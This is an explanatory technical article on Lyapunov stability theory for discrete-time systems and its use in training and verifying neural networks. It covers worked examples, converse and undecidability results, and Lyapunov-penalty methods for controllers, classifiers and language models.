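# Lyapunov stability theory in the training and analysis of neural networks

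## Stability, Lyapunov functions and the discrete-time conditions

Lyapunov stability theory is the study of whether a process settles down, and where. It began with the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 thesis on the stability of motion. Its central tool is the Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step. A ball rolling in a bowl, for example, loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom, where its energy is lowest. Lyapunov saw that the quantity need not be physical energy. We can prove that a process settles by finding any function with the right properties, without solving the equations that describe the process.

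Lyapunov's theory had few readers for decades, until engineers during the Cold War had to show that guidance systems with strongly nonlinear parts were stable. Kalman and Bertram (1960) presented his method to control engineers as the most general approach then available, and they wrote a companion paper on discrete-time systems.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure fits to data. Many networks apply an operation repeatedly, and so does training, so both are candidates for a Lyapunov stability proof. However, such a proof normally covers only the neighbourhood of one point or the inside of one region, while people who call a network "stable" are often making a claim about its behaviour everywhere.

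### Equilibrium, stability and region of attraction

A discrete-time system is a rule for getting from one state to the next:

x(t+1) = f(x(t))

Here the state x is a list of n numbers, t counts the steps, and f maps each state to the next. The sequence x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on is a trajectory. In continuous time, the system is a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x), where f gives the state's velocity instead of its next value. Lyapunov worked with differential equations and most textbooks still do, but neural networks run in steps, so the discrete version fits them better. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) collected the discrete-time theorems and proofs in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* because the only comparable collection they knew of was in German.

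An equilibrium, or fixed point, is a state that the map sends to itself, f(x) = x. In the formulas below, the equilibrium is at zero. This loses no generality, because a shift of coordinates can move any equilibrium there.

The equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start close to it stay close. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε at every later step, where |x| is the Euclidean norm of x. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every trajectory that starts close enough converges to it. Convergence does not guarantee stability. For example, suppose every state on a clock face moves clockwise in small steps towards twelve and stops there. A state that starts just past twelve reaches it only after travelling around the whole dial, so twelve attracts every state but is not stable.

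Exponential stability also requires a minimum speed of convergence. The state must satisfy |x(t)| ≤ C·αᵗ·|x(0)| for some constant C and some α below 1, so the distance to the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence. Some processes converge more slowly. Under the one-dimensional map f(x) = x − x³, for example, small states approach zero only at a rate of about 1/√(2t).

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the process converges to the equilibrium. If this set contains every state, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. It must then be the only equilibrium, since a process that started at a second one would stay there.

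### The indirect method: eigenvalues of the Jacobian

Lyapunov developed two ways to prove stability. One, which textbooks now call the indirect method, replaces the map with its best linear approximation near the equilibrium, so it helps to look at linear systems first.

If x(t+1) = Ax(t) for a square matrix A, then x(t) = Aᵗx(0). An eigenvalue of A is a number λ, possibly complex, for which Av = λv for some nonzero vector v. If the state starts at v, t steps multiply it by λᵗ, which shrinks to zero if |λ| < 1 and grows without bound if |λ| > 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. Every trajectory converges to zero exactly when the spectral radius is below 1, meaning that all eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle. For a linear differential equation dx/dt = Ax, the factor is e^(λt) instead of λᵗ, so every trajectory converges to zero exactly when all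 eigenvalues have negative real parts.

For a nonlinear map f with an equilibrium at zero, let A be the Jacobian there, the matrix of first derivatives. Then f(x) = Ax + g(x), where the remainder g(x) shrinks faster than |x| as x approaches zero. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if the spectral radius of A is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. When the spectral radius is exactly 1, the Jacobian alone does not determine stability. For example, f(x) = x − x³ and f(x) = x + x³ both have derivative 1 at zero, but nearby states move toward zero under the first map and away from it under the second.

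The indirect method takes just one derivative and one eigenvalue computation. On its own, though, it proves only that trajectories that start in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium converge to it, and that neighbourhood may be very large or very small.

### The direct method: a function that falls

The direct method (also known as Lyapunov's second method) can say something about size. It requires a continuous function V that gives each state a number, and a region D around the equilibrium in which three things hold:

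- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in D
- V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x in D except zero

The third line is the decrease condition. If "<" is replaced with "≤", the conditions still guarantee stability but not convergence. In continuous time, the matching condition is that the dot product of the gradient of V and the velocity f(x) is negative, so V decreases along the flow.

To see why this works, let S be the sublevel set of all points of the state space where V is at most some value c. Suppose S is closed and bounded and lies inside D. A trajectory that starts in S stays there, because V starts at or below c and never increases. Since V also never drops below zero, it approaches some limit L. If L were positive, the trajectory would stay in the set where V lies between L and c. That set is closed and bounded and excludes the equilibrium, so the drop V(x) − V(f(x)), which is continuous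 and positive there, has a smallest value γ above zero. Each step would then lower V by at least γ, and after more than c/γ steps V would be negative, which is impossible. So L is zero, and since V vanishes only at the equilibrium, the state converges to it. S therefore lies in the region of attraction.

A slightly stronger decrease condition gives an even shorter proof that the state converges to zero. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, requires V to fall by at least |x|² at every step. Summing these decreases along a trajectory shows that the sum of |x|² over all steps is at most V(x(0)). Since this infinite sum is finite, its terms must go to zero, and so must the state.

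People often know V only inside some ball, and take S to be the part of the ball where V ≤ c. In continuous time, a trajectory would have to cross the boundary of S to leave, and the decrease in V prevents that. In discrete time, a trajectory can jump over the boundary and out of the ball, to a distant point where V is also low. The proof by Bof and colleagues does not address this possibility. Their local theorem still holds because f is continuous and f(0) = 0, so states close enough to the equilibrium cannot jump that far. But for a region of a given size, we must check separately that a single step from S lands in S.

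For a global result the three conditions must hold everywhere and V must also be radially unbounded, which means that V(x) goes to infinity whenever |x| does. This makes every sublevel set bounded, so that each starting state lies in some S to which the proof applies. Without it V can fall for ever while the state runs away. Take the one-dimensional map that halves x when |x| ≤ 1 and doubles it otherwise, and let V(x) = x²/(1 + x⁴). This V rises up to |x| = 1 and sinks back towards zero beyond it, so both halving and doubling lower it, and the decrease condition holds at every state except zero. Yet a start at 1.1 goes off to infinity. (This map has a jump in it, but continuous maps of the plane can behave in the same way.)

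Sometimes the only available V does not decrease at every state. J. P. LaSalle's theorem covers this case, provided V never increases. A trajectory that stays in a closed and bounded set then approaches the largest invariant set on which V stays constant. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (y, x/2) changes V = x² + y² by −¾x² in one step, which is zero whenever x = 0. But a state (0, y) with y ≠ 0 moves to (y, 0), and V decreases on the next step. Only the equilibrium keeps V constant forever, so every trajectory converges to zero.

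### A linear example: spectral radius and operator norm

For linear systems, finding V is plain algebra. Try V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix and the superscript T marks a transpose. After one step V becomes xᵀAᵀPAx, so it falls by exactly |x|² if

AᵀPA − P = −I

with I the identity matrix. This is the discrete-time Lyapunov equation. Its other name is the Stein equation, after the mathematician to whom Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, traces the result. It has a positive definite solution P, one for which xᵀPx is positive at every nonzero x, exactly when the spectral radius of A is below 1. The same holds with any other positive definite matrix Q in place of I.

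Let A have the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the spectral radius is 0.5 and every trajectory converges to zero. The operator norm, the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector in a single step, is about 2.12. The operator norm is never below the spectral radius, and in this example it is more than four times as large.

Writing out the Stein equation entry by entry gives three equations, which one can solve in order:

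- 0.25·P₁₁ − P₁₁ = −1, so P₁₁ = 4/3
- P₁₁ + 0.25·P₁₂ − P₁₂ = 0, so P₁₂ = 16/9
- 4·P₁₁ + 2·P₁₂ + 0.25·P₂₂ − P₂₂ = −1, so P₂₂ = 356/27

P is positive definite because P₁₁ and the determinant of P (1168/81) are both positive. The process runs as follows from the state (0, 1).

| Step | State | Length | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 13.19 |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 2.06 | 12.19 |
| 2 | (2, 0.25) | 2.02 | 7.94 |
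| 3 | (1.5, 0.125) | 1.51 | 3.87 |
| 4 | (1, 0.0625) | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| 5 | (0.625, 0.03125) | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The length more than doubles at the first step and does not drop clearly below its starting value until the fifth. V falls at every step by the square of the length before that step. Someone who watched only the length for a step or two would conclude that the system is unstable.

Since V decreases by |x|² at each step and tends to zero, V(x(0)) equals the sum of the squared lengths of all the states along the trajectory. The same reasoning gives the general solution of the Stein equation as the infinite sum of the matrices (Aᵀ)ᵗAᵗ over t = 0, 1, 2, ….

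So a spectral radius below 1 guarantees convergence in the long run but allows growth at first. An operator norm below 1 rules out growth at every step, but it is a much stronger condition, and a training method that enforces it will reject stable matrices such as this one.

The indirect method follows from the direct one by using V(x) = xᵀPx, with the same P, as the Lyapunov function for a nonlinear map whose Jacobian at zero is A. The linear part lowers V by |x|². The remainder g(x) adds terms that are much smaller than |x|² close to zero, so the total change is still negative in some neighbourhood. The size of this neighbourhood, which the indirect method alone does not give, can be calculated from how quickly g grows.

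### A nonlinear example, and what contraction adds

Now take f(x) = 0.5x + x³ on the real line. The derivative at zero is 0.5, so the indirect method shows that zero is asymptotically stable. For the size of the region, try V(x) = x². Then

V(f(x)) = x²·(0.5 + x²)²

which is smaller than x² exactly when x² < 0.5, that is, when |x| is below about 0.707. Inside that interval V falls and the state converges to zero. At x = ±0.707 the map has two more equilibria, both unstable, since the derivative there is 2. Beyond them everything escapes. From 0.70 the next states are 0.693 and 0.679, and the process slides down to zero. From 0.72 they are 0.733 and 0.761, and a few steps later the state is past 3 and growing rapidly. In this example V finds the region of attraction exactly, which is lucky. In general a sublevel set of V lies inside the region of attraction and may be a good deal smaller.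 And nothing about the derivative at zero gives any warning of what happens at 0.72.

Another approach to stability compares two trajectories with each other rather than one trajectory with an equilibrium. The Lipschitz constant of a map is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between any two inputs. This is the operator norm for a linear map, and the largest operator norm of the Jacobian for a smooth nonlinear map on the whole space. A contraction is a map whose Lipschitz constant is below 1 in some chosen measure of distance, so it brings any two states closer by at least a fixed factor. Banach's fixed point theorem then guarantees exactly one equilibrium, to which every trajectory converges at a geometric rate.

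Whether a map is a contraction depends on the choice of distance. The matrix A of the linear example can stretch a vector's ordinary length by a factor of 2.12, so it is not a contraction in that distance. But when distance is measured by √(xᵀPx), A shrinks every difference between two states to at most about 0.96 of its previous size, which makes it a contraction.

Contraction is a stronger condition than asymptotic stability. Under f(x) = 0.5x + x³, the states 0.6 and 0.7 both converge to zero, but after one step they are at 0.516 and 0.693, and the gap between them has grown from 0.1 to about 0.18. The map is therefore not a contraction in ordinary distance on its region of attraction.

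Machine-learning papers often use "stable" in an even weaker sense. In *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025) call a network stable in the simplest sense if it has a finite Lipschitz constant L, however large L is. For a multilayer network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on L, though often a loose one. This kind of stability limits how much a small change in the input can alter the output of a single pass, and it involves no equilibrium or convergence.

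### Converse theorems: a Lyapunov function exists, but which?

Converse theorems reverse the direct method by showing that if an equilibrium is asymptotically stable, then under mild conditions a Lyapunov function exists. Under those conditions, a failed search for a Lyapunov function means that either the equilibrium is not asymptotically stable or the search missed a function that exists. According to Kellett, mathematicians had settled most of the question of existence for differential equations by the end of the 1950s, with José Luis Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil proving the main results. Gordon proved the first converse theorems for discrete time.

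The usual construction shows why knowing that a Lyapunov function exists is not much practical help. Suppose the equilibrium is exponentially stable, with the constants C and α from above. Bof and colleagues define V(x) as the sum of the squared lengths of the first N states of the trajectory that starts at x. Moving one step along the trajectory removes the first term of the sum and adds a new one at the end, so the change in V is |x(N)|² − |x|². Exponential stability bounds |x(N)|² by C²·α²ᴺ·|x|², which is less than |x|² once N is large enough, so V falls. But computing this V requires following the trajectory from every state, which Lyapunov's method was meant to avoid. It also requires knowing C and α, and therefore already knowing that the system is stable.

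The theorems also do not guarantee that V has a convenient form. The system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y has a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium, which V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves. But no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for this system, and *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) proves that no ratio of polynomials is either. Both forms fail far from the equilibrium, where solutions can grow exponentially before they turn back. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) gives another example, a globally stable system in two variables, with only degree-three terms, that has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

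Peet proved that locally exponentially stable polynomial differential equations have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions, a theorem that *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) discusses alongside the negative results. Korda proved a similar theorem for discrete-time systems controlled by a neural network, under an assumption somewhat stronger than exponential stability. These theorems are one reason people who search for Lyapunov functions by computer tend to fix a bounded region first.

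Stability is provably undecidable for several large classes of systems, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every system in the class, whether it is stable. Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis showed that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for continuous piecewise-affine maps, which consist of linear pieces joined without gaps. The problem is already undecidable with three state variables, according to *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026). Blondel et al. also proved undecidability for saturated linear systems, x(t+1) = sat(Dx(t)), where "sat" cuts every entry off at −1 and 1.

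Korda carried the second result over to neural networks with a one-line identity. A ReLU is the commonest building block of networks, a unit that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero, and

sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

Any saturated linear system is therefore a small ReLU network applied repeatedly to its own output. No program can always decide whether a saturated linear system is globally stable, so no program can always decide this for linear systems with ReLU controllers either.

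For polynomial differential equations, the question stayed open much longer. V. I. Arnold included it in a list of problems in 1976. Korda settled it for plain stability in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026). Korda obtained the result with the AI models ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and takes no intellectual credit for it. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu then settled the question for global asymptotic stability in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026), and had a computer check the main theorem in the proof language Lean. Their theorem covers systems whose terms all have the same odd degree, three or higher, when there are enough variables.

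In this last case, every stable system of the kind considered has a Lyapunov function of one particular algebraic form, and a program can search for it by testing the possible degrees one after another. The search ends with a proof if the system is stable and runs forever otherwise, so a long search without a result doesn't show whether the system is stable.

Undecidability applies to the class as a whole, and many individual systems in it can still be solved with a good guess at V. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to make such guesses. The training needed solved examples. For polynomial systems of low degree, they could draw random systems and have an existing solver look for V. No general method exists for other systems, so there they worked backwards, drawing a random V first and then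 building a system along which it does not rise. On randomly generated polynomial systems, their models found a Lyapunov function in 10.1% of cases, against 2.1% for the best earlier methods. Many of the remaining systems may not have been stable, so the success rate on solvable problems could be higher. The approach is sound as long as something other than the transformer verifies that each guess meets the conditions.

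### Which map does "stable" refer to?

All of these definitions concern an iterated map. Work on neural networks involves at least five different iterated maps, and a proof about one implies nothing about the others.

| Process | State | One step |
|---|---|---|
| A deep network, layer by layer | The numbers that a layer passes on | The next layer |
| A recurrent network over time | The network's internal memory | An update from the memory and the next input |
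| A learned model of a physical system | The physical state, such as position and speed | The model's prediction of the next state |
| A closed loop | The state of the controlled system | The controller's output and the system's response to it |
| Training | All the weights of the network | One update of the weights |

Classical Lyapunov theory fits most closely when a neural network controls a system in a closed loop. If the system evolves by x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) and a network ψ sets the control input u(t) = ψ(x(t)), the next state depends only on the current one. The closed loop also usually has an obvious equilibrium, such as hovering in place for a drone. The theory fits a learned model of a physical system nearly as well, provided the real system has a stable equilibrium for the model to reproduce.

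The layers of an ordinary deep network fit this theory less well. There are only finitely many of them, so convergence in the limit does not apply. Convergence would also be undesirable, because a classifier that brought every input to the same point could not distinguish between classes. The layers also have different weights, so the map changes at every step, and the eigenvalues of the individual maps no longer determine stability. For instance, the matrix A of the linear example and its transpose each have spectral radius 0.5, but applying them alternately multiplies some vectors by 4.49 every two steps. Operator norms still give a valid bound, because the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms.

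Recurrent networks reuse the same weights at every step, but each new input disturbs the state, so there is a fixed equilibrium only while the input stays constant. Some are designed to have several attractors, and a proof of global stability would show that they don't work as intended. In training, the state is the weights, and an equilibrium is a set of weights at which the updates stop. Training can converge to a network that is unstable as a controller.

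### Residual layers as Euler steps

Much of the traffic between differential equations and deep learning goes through one resemblance. To solve dx/dt = X(x) approximately on a computer, the simplest recipe is Euler's method: pick a step size h and move along the current velocity for that long,

x(t+1) = x(t) + h·X(x(t)).

Each layer of a residual network, or ResNet, adds something to its input instead of replacing it. In the basic form, a layer computes x + σ(Ax + b), where A and b are weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU. This is an Euler step in which σ(Ax + b) takes the place of h·X. The designers of ResNets wanted to make very deep networks trainable and, as Ehrhardt and colleagues point out, did not have Euler steps in mind. But the resemblance suggests building stable networks by starting from a stable differential equation and turning its Euler steps into layers.

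The stability does not survive automatically. Take dx/dt = −ax with a positive number a, whose solutions all decay to zero. An Euler step gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ha)·x(t)

and this converges only if |1 − ha| < 1, which means that h must be below 2/a. With a = 10, a step of 0.05 halves the state each time. A step of 0.15 also halves it but flips its sign. At 0.2 the state jumps back and forth for ever, and at 0.25 each step multiplies it by −1.5, so it grows without limit while the equation it is supposed to imitate goes calmly to zero.

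A bound of the same form holds far more widely. If X is the downhill direction of a convex, bowl-shaped function whose gradient has Lipschitz constant L, an Euler step never increases the distance between two states as long as h is at most 2/L. (Gradient descent is exactly such a step, which is why the same number limits its step size.)

For some stable differential equations, Euler's method is unstable at every step size. A frictionless oscillator, dx/dt = p and dp/dt = −x, circles its equilibrium at constant energy, so it is stable but not asymptotically stable. Each Euler step of size h multiplies the energy by 1 + h², so the energy grows exponentially for any h > 0. With h = 0.1, it reaches 2.7 times its initial value after 100 steps.

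An ordinary residual layer has no explicit step size h. The size of its weights acts as the step size, so training can push the layer past the stability limit by making the weights larger.

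## Penalising violations of the decrease condition during training

Ordinary training makes a network's outputs accurate but does nothing to keep an iterated map stable. The most direct remedy is a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss that encourages stability without guaranteeing it. One chooses a function V, samples states, takes one step from each, and adds a penalty to the loss wherever V does not decrease. This method needs only samples and gradients, and researchers have tried it on controllers, image classifiers and language models.

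### The Lyapunov risk

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, named this penalty the Lyapunov risk and wrote it for continuous time. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use a discrete-time version, the average over the sampled states of

ReLU(V(f(x)) − V(x) + m) + w·ReLU(ρ·min(|x|, r) − V(x))

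V is usually a neural network too. The first term is zero if one step lowers V by at least the margin m, and otherwise it grows with the shortfall. The second term, with weight w, pushes V to be positive. For states within a distance r of the equilibrium, it is zero if V(x) is at least ρ|x|. For states further out, it is zero if V(x) is at least ρr. The condition V(0) = 0 needs no penalty term, because V(x) is defined as the network's output at x minus its output at zero.

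Take the map f(x) = 0.5x + x³ again, with V(x) = x² and m = 0.01. The first term comes out as follows.

| State | Next state | Change in V | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | −0.0019 | 0.0081 |
| 0.4 | 0.264 | −0.0903 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.912 | +0.1917 | 0.2017 |

The state 0.8 lies outside the region of attraction, and V rises there, which adds to the loss. At the state 0.05, V falls, but by less than the margin, so this state also adds to the loss.

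Without the margin, a constant V would incur no penalty, although the decrease condition requires a strict decrease. The margin also leaves some room for states between the samples, where V may decrease by less. The size of m means little on its own, because scaling V up can make any decrease meet the margin. Doubling V, for example, doubles every decrease but also makes V twice as steep.

Without margins, a V that is zero everywhere has zero risk whatever f is, because it never rises and is never negative. The original risk of Chang and colleagues has this flaw as written, although the check they run after training would reject such a V. Gradient descent may move towards a zero V, because halving V halves every violation without making the system more stable. The margins ρ and m rule out this solution.

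Another way is to build positivity into V, for example by adding a small multiple of the state's size to a network output that cannot be negative. *Lyapunov-Net* (2021) does this, which leaves only the decrease term in the loss. This avoids having to tune the weights between several loss terms, which *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) reports is very hard.

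The same problem appears in other forms. *Multi-CONDOR* (2026) trains robot motions by encoding each state into a simpler space, running a reference system with known attractors in that space, and penalising differences between the encoded and reference trajectories. This penalty is zero for any robot motion if the encoder sends every state to the same equilibrium, so the method adds a second penalty when consecutive encoded states are too close together.

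### Which weights the penalty changes

The decrease term depends on both V and f, so training can use its gradient to change either. If f is fixed, training searches for a proof of stability and leaves the system unchanged. This requires only observed pairs of a state and its successor, not a formula for f. If V is fixed, training changes the system until V falls along its trajectories.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli train both V and a controller. Because the physics is known, the gradient can pass from V through the physics into the controller's weights. Training both from random weights often fails to converge, so they first train the controller to imitate a standard linear controller.

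Wang, Gao and Pajic (2020), in *Deep Learning for Stable Monotone Dynamical Systems*, apply the penalty to a learned model of a physical system, updating V and the model in turn. In one test, the network predicted a population model with 20 state variables 3,500 steps ahead, using its own outputs as inputs. Adding the Lyapunov term reduced the error relative to the true values from 1.30 to 0.097. On a biochemical model with 21 variables, it reduced the error only from 0.63 to 0.55.

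These networks took only the current state as input. When the input was the last 100 states, the error on the biochemical model was 0.033 with the Lyapunov term and 0.175 without it. But a plain network, with neither the Lyapunov term nor the paper's monotonicity constraint, reached 0.038, so the benefit depends heavily on the rest of the design. Both real systems were also already stable, so the penalty gave the network correct information about them.

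### LyaNet: the prediction loss as V

*LyaNet* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, 2022) applies the idea to classifiers. Its network is a neural differential equation, the continuous-time counterpart of a residual network. The hidden state η follows dη/dt = f(η, x, t) from time 0 to time 1, where x is the input image, and an output layer turns the final state into a prediction. In ordinary training, the loss depends only on that prediction and places no constraint on the path the hidden state takes.

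LyaNet takes as V the loss that the output layer would give at the current hidden state, for the correct label. So V is low wherever the network would already classify the image correctly. The penalty at a state is

max(0, dV/dt + κV)

where κ is a chosen rate. If it is zero along the whole path, the prediction loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt). A flat V is no danger here, because a single output layer can't give a low loss for two different labels at the same state. The gradient changes f and the output layer, and so V itself shifts somewhat during training.

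There are two ways to choose the states. The Monte Carlo version draws states and times at random from a region that should contain every state the network visits, so training doesn't require solving the differential equation. The authors found that 500 samples were enough for a 100-dimensional hidden state. The path version solves the equation and penalises violations at states along the solution, requiring V to shrink by a factor of 1 − κ from one time point to the next.

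On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the Monte Carlo version lowered the test error to 17.2%, from 18.5% for the same network under ordinary training. The error fell more under an adversarial attack that could shift each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, from 75.7% to 59.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, the error under attack fell from 77.9% to 46.3%.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the error under this attack fell only from 92.8% to 91.1%, and an ordinary ResNet-18 did equally well. The path version slightly increased this error on all three datasets. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that its time steps were too coarse, since they proved their robustness result only for continuous time.

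Luo, Zou and colleagues (2024) later retested LyaNet in *FxTS-Net*. Under a multi-step attack with the same pixel limit, its error on CIFAR-10 was 38.3%, against 38.2% for the neural differential equation and 37.6% for ResNet-18. LyaNet no longer had an advantage there, although it still did better on Fashion-MNIST and against some other attacks. The two evaluations are hard to compare because the ordinary neural differential equation had an error of 75.7% in the earlier one and 38.2% in the later one. The details of the attack therefore mattered more than the training method.

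Luo and colleagues also propose a successor. An exponential rate leaves some loss over at time 1 (37% of the starting value if κ = 1), and they want the state to arrive on time. Their V is half the squared distance to a target state, which they find by taking a few gradient steps on the prediction loss from the point where the trajectory ended. V must fall at a rate of at least

α₁·V^(1+1/μ) + α₂·V^(1−1/μ)

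which guarantees arrival by time μπ/(2√(α₁α₂)). Their best settings, μ = 2, α₁ = 10 and α₂ = 1, put this at 0.99, just inside the available time. The error on CIFAR-10 was 16.2% on clean images and 36.0% under the multi-step attack, in both cases the lowest of the four networks they compared.

However, with μ = 2 this condition requires a minimum inward speed however close the state is to the target. No continuous f can point inward at that speed from every side, so the penalty can't be zero throughout any neighbourhood of the target. The penalty is still useful for pushing trajectories in the training data towards the target, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025) continues this line of work.

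### Power grids: penalising a controller only where V fails to fall

An electricity grid's frequency has to return to its set value after a disturbance such as the loss of a line. Batteries and solar plants can help by changing their output within fractions of a second, and a neural network can decide by how much. For idealised grids without electrical resistance, a known energy function can serve as V, but no such function is known for real grids.

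Cui and Zhang (2021), in *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability*, therefore learn V first, with a simple linear controller in place. They then fix V and train the neural controller by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions in a simulated grid and adjusts to reduce a cost. The cost combines the largest frequency deviation with the control effort. The extra term is

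ReLU(dV/dt + β(V − V*))

where V* is the value at the equilibrium. Unlike weight decay, which pulls on every weight all the time, this term is zero wherever the controller already makes V fall fast enough. With β = 0.005 it asks for very little, a fall of about 1% over the two seconds of each training simulation.

In a standard test grid with 10 generators, the controller trained with the Lyapunov term cut the cost by about 19% compared with the linear controller, while the one trained without it cut the cost by 14%. The term lowered the cost, rather than raising it as one would expect of an extra constraint, because it removed diverging trajectories, which had high costs. In one simulation, two lines failed after six seconds. The controller trained with the term restored the frequency within two seconds, while the one trained without it diverged. On a larger grid with 100 generators, the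 median cost was 0.857 of the linear controller's with the term and 0.900 without it.

Cui and Zhang first learn V for the grid under the linear controller, but a Lyapunov function for one closed loop need not be one for another. The method can therefore penalise good controllers that need a different V. They tried alternating between learning V and training the controller, and saw no obvious improvement.

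They also do not claim to have proved stability. V met the conditions at 99.9% of the sampled states, and they leave checking them across a whole region to future work.

### Newer uses

For controllers, training with the penalty is now followed by verification. Ledesma Martin and Pauli minimise the risk and then pass V and the controller to a verifier, a program that either proves the decrease condition for every state in a region or returns a state that violates it. They then add the violating states to the training data.

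In large pretrained networks, the penalty is mostly used on its own. *Visual Prompt-Agnostic Evolution* (2026) works with prompts, small sets of learned vectors that adapt an image model to a new task. It penalises any rise of a quadratic function V from one layer to the next. When V rises over several layers in a row, the rises add up to its last value minus its first, so the penalty over those layers doesn't depend on the values in between.

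*ControlJEPA* (2026) adds a similar term while fine-tuning language models, to keep the hidden states within a narrow tube from one token to the next. The condition is V(t+1) ≤ γV(t) + τ, so V has to shrink only until it reaches a level set by the tolerance τ. The method replaces the ReLU with softplus, the smooth function ln(1 + eᶻ). Although the penalty is off when the model generates text, the hidden states still drifted less on unseen examples than after ordinary fine-tuning.

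During training the penalty levelled off near 0.69, the value of softplus at z = 0. *ControlJEPA* describes this as the minimum of softplus and a sign that the condition holds, but softplus keeps falling towards zero as z becomes more negative. An average of 0.69 shows only that the condition holds on average, with little or nothing to spare, and some steps may well violate it.

### What a zero penalty proves

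*Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (2021) points out that a true Lyapunov function has zero risk for any choice of samples. This holds when the risk has no margins. Zero risk doesn't prove that a function is a Lyapunov function, because it shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states.

If 1,000 fresh random states all satisfy the decrease condition, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of states, weighted by how often we sample them, violate it. Those violations can still matter. For example, V can't decrease at a second equilibrium because the state doesn't move there, but random samples will almost never hit that single point.

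To cover every state, we need to know how fast things can change between samples. Write g(x) = V(f(x)) − V(x) for the change in V over one step, and suppose that g changes by at most L per unit of distance. If V has Lipschitz constant 2 and f has Lipschitz constant 4, for example, then L = 2·(4 + 1) = 10 will do. Now suppose that V falls by more than m at every sample, and that every state x has a sample s within distance m/L. Then

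g(x) ≤ g(s) + L·|x − s| < −m + L·(m/L) = 0

so V falls at x too. *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems* (2016) proves a more general version, which allows jumps in g and a different margin at each sample. Scaling V up doesn't help, since m and L grow by the same factor.

In one dimension, proving the decrease condition on an interval can take few samples. For f(x) = 0.5x + x³ and V(x) = x², let g(x) = V(f(x)) − V(x) be the change in V over one step. Between x = 0.12 and x = 0.6, the slope of g stays below 0.44 in magnitude and V falls by more than 0.01 at each step, so eleven evenly spaced samples are enough to prove the condition on the whole interval.

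The number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension. If L = 10 and m = 0.1, every state must lie within 0.01 of a sample. On the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, samples can then be 0.02 apart along each axis, which requires 100 per axis and 100ⁿ in total.

| Dimensions | Samples | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 12 days |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |

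This count measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. With Euclidean distance, the corners of each small cube are √n times further from its centre, so the grid needs about √n times as many points per axis, according to the count in *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous, Inelastic, Frictional Impacts* (2021). In six dimensions, this multiplies the total number of points by 216. Overestimating L by a factor of ten multiplies the number of samples by 10ⁿ. LyaNet's 500 random samples in 100 dimensions are therefore far too few to form a cover.

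An even grid wastes many samples where V falls steeply. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, cite an earlier method that took 9 million evenly spaced samples for one oscillator with two state variables. Their method adds samples only where the proof still fails. It needed a few thousand for systems with two or three variables, in the best case less than 0.01% of what the earlier method used. In the worst case, the number of samples still grows exponentially.

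### Why a fixed margin fails at the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, f(0) = 0, so V(f(0)) − V(0) = 0 and V cannot decrease by any positive margin. The bound L used in the covering argument also limits the decrease at a nearby state x to at most L·|x|. No state closer to the equilibrium than m/L can therefore meet the margin m. For L = 10 and m = 0.1, this distance is 0.01.

The actual gap is often wider, because a smooth V is flat at its lowest point. In the example with V(x) = x² and m = 0.01, the margin condition fails for every state within about 0.12 of zero, even though all these states converge to it. Trained networks show the same pattern. The last 0.1% of violations that Cui and Zhang found were at frequencies close to the equilibrium value. *Lyapunov-Net* also mentions earlier work in which the learned V violated the condition in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

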